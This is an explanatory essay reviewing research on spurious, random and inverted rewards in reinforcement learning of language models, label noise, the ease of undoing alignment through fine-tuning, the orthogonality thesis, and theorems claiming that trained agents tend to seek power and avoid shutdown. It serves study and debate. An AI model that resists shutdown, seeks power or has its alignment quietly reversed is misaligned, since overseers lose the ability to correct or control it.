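In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters and extra pretraining on maths. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

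| Responses that earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, chosen by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin-flip reward gives the model no objective. The 21.4-point gain was only in correctness, which had no effect on the rewards, so it is not evidence that a model can learn an arbitrary goal.

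Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, gained little or nothing from rewards assigned by coin flip or given for wrong answers, and some got worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

To reward wrong answers, Shao and colleagues picked training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that gave that answer. All other answers, including the right one, earned nothing, so the reward was not an inverted objective, though the result can look like success with one. They suggest two reasons why this helped. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward often went to largely sound reasoning, and a response had to state a clear final answer to earn the reward.

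A true inversion gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic problems of five or ten steps. Accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards and quickly collapsed with inverted ones. The researchers present the collapse as damage to the model's mathematical ability, but accuracy would also collapse if the model had learned the inverted reward. Almost any number is a wrong answer to a ten-step calculation, so this objective is as easy as losing at Pong, and the result is no evidence that the model could learn a demanding opposite goal.

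### Why would a coin flip help?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unusually, writes Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it cannot run the code and has to guess the output. Its accuracy is 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without it. Training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues got much of the same accuracy gain without training by making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama is bad at this kind of reasoning.

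So random rewards can strengthen a habit, and in this model the habit happens to be useful. The reason they strengthen it is less clear, because random rewards should weaken each habit as often as they strengthen it.

One possible explanation is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With the usual setting, the update stops moving the probability further once it is more than 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit is 1.02, so clipping never limits an increase, because a probability can't exceed 1. Over many coin-flip rewards, this difference could favour whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, coin-flip rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though results varied a lot between runs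 and some still improved. They were cautious about this explanation in 2025 but presented it as the main one in a February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite in the same model. Several of their runs improved without clipping, and performance sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it looks, because the unclipped part largely averages out over many coin flips, while a small bias can accumulate. Their training runs are better evidence and leave the explanation in doubt.

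Wu and colleagues think the model had already seen the test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none word for word. Coin-flip rewards may therefore just make it easier for the model to recall answers it has memorised. They brought no reliable improvement on the newly generated arithmetic problems.

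Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score of 49.4% probably understated the ability of Qwen's base model. The model scores much higher without the standard chat formatting that most tests add to questions, and much of the apparent gain from training only raised its score to that level.

Memorised answers can't fully explain the gains, because the model also learned to write more code and later experiments found gains on new problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the model's internal layers, does support the memory account. It reports that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what the study is meant to explain.

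Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit and weak ones don't. Suppose that n of the G responses in a group are correct. Under the correct reward (and leaving out the division by the standard deviation), the correct responses have a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. With coin flips, the expected loss of that advantage is

expected loss = n(G − n)/G

In a group of 16 responses, this value is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues conclude that coin-flip rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, and show that less of that harm comes from rewarding wrong answers.

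The formula explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. The expected loss always equals the full advantage that the correct reward would have given, so the coin flips do not favour correct responses on average. The expected loss is also the same for 2 correct responses as for 14.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model that had learned from the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, improved when coin flips decided its rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On harder training problems, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. The case is weaker, though, because Shao and colleagues did get gains from the 1.5B model, only more slowly, and because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their improved Llama came from models that had probably seen MATH-500.

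### The same coin flips for two models

Strong and weak models write different responses, so a difference in what they learn could come from the responses themselves or from how each model learns from them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. The earlier copy came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The later copy had trained on another 5 billion tokens (0.13% more) from the start of mid-training, a stage that uses selected high-quality and task-focused text.

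Each copy wrote a set of responses to newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained each copy on both sets separately, keeping every response's coin flip the same for both copies. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

| Copy that wrote the responses | Copy that learned from them | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Final accuracy of the best run |
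|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this, because both copies trained on the same wrong answers that had earned a reward by luck. The problems were new, so memorised test answers can't explain it either, although the later copy may have been trained on similar problems.

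The result for the earlier copy's responses depends almost entirely on one run. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and the best run accounts for 66.5 of those. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average, no more than the earlier copy did. With the later copy's responses, the runs other than the best one still gained nearly 12 points each on average, so that comparison provides most of the evidence.

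In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used a copy of the model from later in mid-training, replaced every maths question with random tokens, and again rewarded responses by coin flip. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model saw no problems and received no informative rewards, so it can't have learned arithmetic from this training. It more likely became better at using what it already knew, and Mao and colleagues allow that the change could be as shallow as producing answers more reliably.

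### Three stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues then trained copies from throughout OLMo-2's development, with either correct rewards or coin flips, and describe three stages.

- In the dormant stage, neither reward helps. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems by an average of 0.4 points and coin flips by 0.5.
- In the receptive stage, correct rewards work but coin flips do little. At the end of pretraining, the average gains were 79.5 and 4.3 points.
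- In the autodidactic (self-taught) stage, even coin flips can produce large gains. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The last stage is not stable. Across 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect of coin-flip rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the finished OLMo-2 base model. It also means that "stage" overstates how consistent the pattern is, at least for coin-flip rewards.

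The move from dormant to receptive is better established, and it matters more for learnability. With the same reward, algorithm and network size, a copy pretrained on little text could not learn from correct rewards, while one pretrained on more text could. This difference was not visible in their accuracy before reinforcement learning. Two copies that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards.

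The change also came at different times for different tasks. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, training with correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions that require looking up invented facts, where guessing would give 25%, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. Mao and colleagues define "reachability" as the best average performance that a permitted set of training methods can get from a given model within a given budget. This is close to learnability, but it explicitly depends on the starting model.

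### Training on wrong labels

Rewards set by coin flip contain no information, and a fully inverted reward is too easy to satisfy. Training sets with some wrong answers fall between the two, because a model has to learn each wrong answer individually.

A simple theory predicts how much errors in the reward should matter. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of unreliable checkers, measure the remaining signal as

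J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

A perfect checker has a J of 1, one that guesses at random has a J of 0, and one that is always wrong has a J of −1. If the errors are random, learning should slow in proportion to J, drift at 0 and reverse below 0. Qwen2.5-7B fits the first prediction well. In one of the surveyed studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2, and the model still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, when J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. J measures only the checker, so it can't explain why models respond differently to the same errors.

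The theory also fails for the wrong-answer reward that raised Qwen's score by 24.1 points. Some wrong answers earned that reward and correct answers never did, so J was below 0. However, its errors favoured answers the model had reached by reasoning it often uses, so they were not random.

To study what models learn from wrong labels themselves, Rahman and colleagues replaced 0% to 90% of the correct answers in sets of 2,048 problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science tests with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's test results got worse when 50% or more were wrong.

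In most cases, models earned less reward during training as more labels were wrong, so wrong answers were harder to learn than right ones. Llama on maths was an exception. It fitted wrong answers nearly as fast as right ones, and its training curves were almost identical at every level of corruption. It did this by memorising, and its written reasoning often failed to support its answers even when they were correct. With eight training problems and correct labels, Llama came close to its maximum reward in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 302 steps and gained 29.7. The agents in mazes with randomly reversed rewards showed the same gap between fitting a reward and learning something that carries over to new cases.

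Each wrong label was an answer that the model already gave fairly often. A random number would be much harder to learn, because the model might never write it and so never earn the reward. The finding that Llama learned right and wrong answers equally fast therefore applies only to wrong answers that it was already producing.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. The model family alone is not the cause of Qwen's tolerance for wrong labels, because Qwen lost that tolerance on the algorithmic puzzles, which probably appear less often in its pretraining text. Rahman and colleagues also tested pretraining directly by training a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters on another 52 billion tokens of maths text, then fine-tuning it on 43,500 problems with fully written-out reasoning. With 70% of the labels wrong, this model improved clearly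 on test problems, while the same fine-tuning without the extra pretraining brought no meaningful improvement. This is the most direct evidence here that pretraining changes what a model learns from a given reward, because only the pretraining differed.

### Training towards a preference and back

If pretraining favours some behaviour, then training a model away from it should take more training than returning the model to it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this for alignment, the further training that makes a model follow its developers' preferences. They define inverse alignment as returning an aligned model to near its original behaviour with far less data than the alignment took.

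Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. In their theory, when a pretrained and aligned model is trained on a small third dataset, its fit to the alignment data deteriorates faster than its fit to the pretraining data. If the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, it deteriorates faster by a factor proportional to k. They report the expected pattern in experiments on several models: performance on the aligned behaviour falls quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model is near its pretrained behaviour. The effect is stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

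The two directions therefore take very different amounts of training, but one moves the model away from its starting point and the other returns it there, so the comparison does not show that the developers' preferences are harder to learn than their opposites. The theory also concerns fine-tuning on examples, and training on a reward may work differently. OpenAI's accidental sign flip did involve a reward, but its model could already write in both tones. Testing whether a preference and its reverse are equally learnable would require a model whose pretraining put it about equally far from both, or two models with opposite starting points, each trained in both directions.

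## Is competence independent of the goal?

The claim that competence does not depend on the goal can mean at least three things:

- Equal cost: an agent can learn every goal with the same amount of experience and computation.
- Eventual competence: an agent can become highly capable at any goal, though some goals may cost far more than others.
- Cheap redirection: an agent that is already capable can switch to any other goal at little extra cost.

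The name of the orthogonality thesis makes it easy to confuse the claim that unusual combinations of intelligence and goals are possible with the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that people often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

Each version of the claim needs different evidence. One fair comparison in which an agent learns two goals at different speeds would refute the claim that all goals take equal training, although it is hard to say what makes a comparison fair. Only a proof of impossibility could refute the claim that an agent can eventually become competent at any goal, because another algorithm or more training might succeed where one training run failed. Experiments that give agents their goals after training can test the claim that redirecting a trained agent takes little further training,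 but a fair accounting has to include the training that prepared the agents.

### Equal cost and the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems often come up in this debate. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) summarises them as showing that all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose four cells contain the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in an unknown order, and an agent looks into one cell at a time until it finds the 4. Whatever rule the agent uses to choose the next cell, it finds the 4 on its first look in six of the 24 possible arrangements, and on its second, third and fourth looks in six each, so the average is always 2.5 looks.

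Now suppose the rewards can only rise or fall steadily from left to right. An agent that starts at the left end and jumps to the right end if it finds a 1 needs 1.5 looks on average. An agent that checks the cells from left to right still needs 2.5. Once the goals have some regularity, one algorithm can be better than another.

The example also provides an argument against the idea that all reward functions are equally hard to learn. Since the average over all 24 arrangements is 2.5 looks, an agent that learned them all equally fast would average 2.5 looks on each. Searching in random order achieves this, but it can't take advantage of patterns. Any agent that does better than random search on orderly rewards must do worse on some others. The argument applies only if the agent has to discover the rewards. If someone tells it where the 4 is, it needs only one look in every arrangement.

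Wolpert makes a similar point about opposite algorithms. If the aim is to find low values, an algorithm that heads downhill beats one that heads uphill on some functions and loses to it on others, and the wins and losses are equal when weighted by size.

The theorems do not show that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* starts from a sharper version: algorithms have equal average performance over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each function's values. Their *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* adds the condition that each function is equally likely, and extends the theorem to unequal probabilities.

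Sets closed under permutation are rare. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, so there are 256 functions that assign yes or no to each combination. These functions form about 10^77 non-empty sets, of which only 511 are closed under permutation, by Igel and Toussaint's formula. Rarity alone proves little, because the problems people care about are not a random set. A stronger argument is that a set isn't closed if the value must change by less than its full range between neighbouring states, since some rearrangement puts the highest value next to the lowest. Rewards based on a robot's speed or its distance from a target are limited in this way.

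*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same case for machine learning in general. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces some data. Real datasets compress well, unlike nearly all uniformly random data, and neural networks are biased toward functions of low complexity. Even in convolutional networks, which were designed for images, this bias was useful on tabular data.

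Wolpert warns that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough to choose an algorithm for them, because performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the particular distribution. The theorems therefore can't show whether a given network will learn a given goal easily.

### What the thesis leaves out

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis never claimed that all goals are equally easy to combine with high intelligence. Armstrong (2013) begins *General Purpose Intelligence* by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. He then claims that highly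 intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

Armstrong makes this claim about possible agents and does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely in any process that produces agents. Anyone who denies it must hold that, for some feasible goal, no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever train a highly capable agent to follow it, and that a society with a million years and huge resources would also fail to build one. No experiment with current algorithms comes close to showing that. But Armstrong also says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build. He finds it more plausible that human designers cannot reach some kinds of goals than that all superintelligent agents would end up with the same few goals.

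In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent also need not be complicated or defective, because pursuing the goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. To test this for a given goal, he imagines aliens offering people enormous wealth for achieving it. If the goal were to make paperclips, people could work out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well.

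The thesis does not claim that an agent could be competent at goals nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or making the SHA-512 hash of the state of the universe equal zero. (A hash function scrambles data into a fixed-length number, and a random attempt would produce any particular SHA-512 value with a probability below 10^−154.) Yudkowsky also says that the thesis does not apply to every design or every way of building agents.

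### Does unequal learnability contradict the thesis?

Whether a hard reward falls under these exceptions depends on why it is hard. A structureless reward in a room with 300 light switches needs a separate random number for each of about 2 × 10^90 switch combinations. Writing them all down would take more atoms than the observable universe contains, so Armstrong's exception clearly covers this goal. It does not cover a structureless reward on the five-by-five grid, because a table can hold that reward's 25 numbers.

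A hidden sparse reward, by contrast, can make an easy goal hard to learn. In the task with ten steps and four actions, the one correct sequence takes only 20 bits to write down, and an agent given that sequence could act perfectly at once. An agent that has to find it by trial and error needs millions of timesteps. By the alien test, the goal is easy for anyone who knows what the aliens are paying for, and the difficulty comes from using a reward to communicate it.

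The same is true when a step penalty speeds up learning, and when a network takes a long time to fit the jagged value function of a simple reward. In both cases, a different reward or network makes the same goal much easier to learn. These results are evidence about ways of building agents, which the thesis does not cover.

Unequal learnability contradicts the claim that all goals are equally difficult, but not the orthogonality thesis, which makes an exception for intractable goals. If "tractable" meant "learnable", however, the thesis would be trivially true, since it would claim only that agents can learn the goals they can learn. Yudkowsky tries to prevent this by counting a goal as intractable only if it is hard to find actions that achieve it. If it were unusually hard for an agent to keep pursuing a goal, or to build successors that share it, that would count against the strong form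 of the thesis. He reports that the researcher Paul Christiano gives some probability to the related idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful agents, for instance because training can supervise only goals defined directly in terms of sensory data. Learning curves for games and simulated robots do not test whether goals remain stable in such agents.

### The price of being ready for any goal

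In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge accepts that people could design an agent for any goal but questions whether one agent could switch between arbitrary goals while running. An agent with a separate world model, planner and reward function could switch easily, because replacing the reward function would leave the other two parts intact. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so designers usually train a policy or value function that stores the results of planning for one reward. Such an agent is fast, but what it has learned may be useless for another reward. A network trained only on reward can also discard any information about the world that its own goal does not require.

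The trade-off exists even on the five-by-five grid. A policy for one goal is a list of 25 actions. A table of the dynamics has 100 entries, and the agent must sweep through it about eight times to plan a route to a new corner. Storing a separate policy for each of the 25 possible goal cells would avoid the planning but require 625 entries.

Armstrong argues the other side by imagining an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A simpler agent with any goal could ask it which action would serve that goal best, and the two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Since every superintelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, it would be strange if this skill worked for only a few goals. Millidge's account shows how that could happen, because an agent that learns only values for one reward never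 makes general predictions. The disagreement is then about how many more resources it takes to build a system that does.

Theoretical work on agents that explore before they have a goal partly answers this question for small environments. Preparing for every possible reward can take far more experience than preparing for a long but limited list. Redirecting an agent may therefore take little experience within a large family of goals but a great deal across all possible goals. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that pretrained models have this limited flexibility, since they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data.

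Millidge attributes the disadvantage of generality to the no-free-lunch theorem, but the argument doesn't need the theorem and fits it poorly, because the theorem is about functions that an algorithm has to discover by sampling. An agent that has an accurate world model and is told its new reward function only has to plan.

A general agent has to be told its goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if an agent does not know which of a sufficiently varied set of rewards is the true one, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. For example, if one of two states carries the reward and the agent does not know which, the safest policy is to alternate between them and collect half. A general agent therefore has to turn a description of a goal into behaviour, and the extra difficulty comes from this step.

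### Do goals change as agents become more intelligent?

Millidge's criticism is about how much computation orthogonality requires. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, doubts that agents have separate parts for intelligence and goals. If the strong form of orthogonality were true, the shortest program for an agent should be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. Taylor argues that real agents do not divide so neatly. Their values shift as they become more intelligent, but do not all converge on the same point. Taylor calls this relation oblique, as opposed to orthogonal or diagonal.

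One reason is that agents express their goals in terms of what they believe exists. Suppose an agent wants to guard the room next to the kitchen, then finds that the house has more rooms than it thought and that they connect differently. Several rooms may now fit the description, or none may. The agent has to reinterpret its goal, but the old goal doesn't specify how. Taylor thinks that major advances in understanding, such as those in physics, create the same problem on a larger scale.

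A commenter on Taylor's essay asked why an agent's goals must be tractable, since people often want things they cannot achieve. Taylor replied that the agent must at least be able to represent the goal. An animal that cannot do mathematics, for example, will not value mathematical beauty. Taylor's reply is a good objection to the idea that any level of intelligence could go with any goal. It is a weaker objection to Armstrong's version, which is only about highly intelligent agents, because they can represent more goals than simple agents can.

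Reinforcement learning experiments provide little evidence about how far values shift, because the designer fixes the reward outside the agent. However much the agent learns, the reward in the grid's north-east corner stays at 1. Any shift would have to occur in whatever goal the agent forms for itself. Taylor guesses that the angle between values and intelligence is only about 3 degrees, where 0 would mean they move together, and a commenter guessed 60. Taylor admits that it is unclear what such a number would measure.

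*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further, granting that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but arguing that competition would work against it. The agent would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its changing picture of the physical world and resist changes to its own motives, while its rivals pursued intelligence and power directly. The essay does not estimate the size of this disadvantage, and a simple goal might add very little to the computation a superintelligent agent already does. The essay also concedes that an agent with such a goal might win early and shut out its competitors before selection could take effect.

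### Simple goals that people would not want

Critics of orthogonality sometimes argue that dangerous goals are unlikely because arbitrary goals are hard to learn. The main reply is that a goal can be unwelcome without being arbitrary in the technical sense. Bostrom says that an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand or maximise the number of paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

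A reward equal to the number of paperclips is highly structured. It has a short description, one more paperclip raises it by one, and similar states usually have similar counts. A network that can't learn a random reward for every state could still learn this one. If a bias toward simplicity makes some goals harder to learn, the first affected may be those with many conditions and exceptions, which could include the goals people care about most.

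The reply has limits. A goal with a short description in English may be a complicated function of camera images, and a paperclip reward would be sparse for an agent that starts with a pile of wire and moves at random. Rewards for cutting and bending the wire would help, as intermediate rewards did for obtaining diamonds in Minecraft. The comparison with human values also changes for a model pretrained on human writing, because that writing contains far more about fairness than about valuing paperclips for their own sake. The reply shows that simple unwanted goals remain possible even if structureless rewards are hard to learn, but not that training is likely to produce such goals.

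### What does "most reward functions" mean?

Some arguments about AI risk use counts of reward functions to try to show what agents are likely to do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with Pac-Man. Suppose the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and survival in four, so most assignments favour staying alive.

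As in the earlier proof about optimal policies, "most" means most permutations in a reward function's orbit, but here the agent's decisions only need to be retargetable, not optimal. This means that if an assignment of values leads the agent to choose death, swapping some of those values leads it to choose survival. An agent that runs into the ghost regardless of the values is not retargetable.

The argument therefore depends partly on which rewards an algorithm can learn. If an algorithm never finds a hidden reward, moving that reward does not change its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game that most algorithms played poorly for years, and argue that reinforcement learning will become more retargetable as it becomes more powerful. On this view, unequal learnability weakens the tendency of today's agents to seek power, and that tendency will grow as learning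 algorithms improve.

The orbit is also an odd sample of goals. Any orbit is closed under permutation, so no search algorithm beats random search on average across it. On the five-by-five grid, the closeness reward has about 1.6 × 10^18 distinct rearrangements. Only four of them, one for each corner, have no neighbouring cells that differ by more than one eighth. Nearly all the others are jagged, and a network that favours smooth functions would learn them slowly if the environment were larger. This matters little in the Pac-Man example, where the agent only has to compare three outcomes, but it matters more when the argument counts rewards over a vast number of states.

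Doing well on a reward also does not show that an agent holds it as a goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals that training could have produced, meaning those for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are the best ones. They assume that the agent ends up with any of these goals with equal probability.

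The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects once. Suppose shutting down is best under some goal. Swapping the final state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. The swap involves only states the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well. If nine states allow such a swap, at least nine goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutting down.

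The proof assumes that all rewards are at least zero, that the discount factor is high enough, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that the goal is chosen at random, which is the most doubtful assumption. It implies that training has no influence on the rewards of unseen states, but a neural network extends what it has learned to similar states.

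In Krakovna and Kramar's own example, an agent trained in the game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end ignored the coin when it was elsewhere and ran to the end. It had learned a simple but wrong goal. Most of the reward functions that fit the training levels would assign unrelated numbers to the new states, so if one had been picked at random, the agent's behaviour there would probably have looked arbitrary.

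Weighting each goal by how easily a network learns it would be more realistic, but the weights would depend on the network and its training data. The conclusion about shutdown might still hold, since an agent that has shut down cannot reach the end of a level or make paperclips. But it would then depend on what those simple goals require, not on how many permutations favour staying on.
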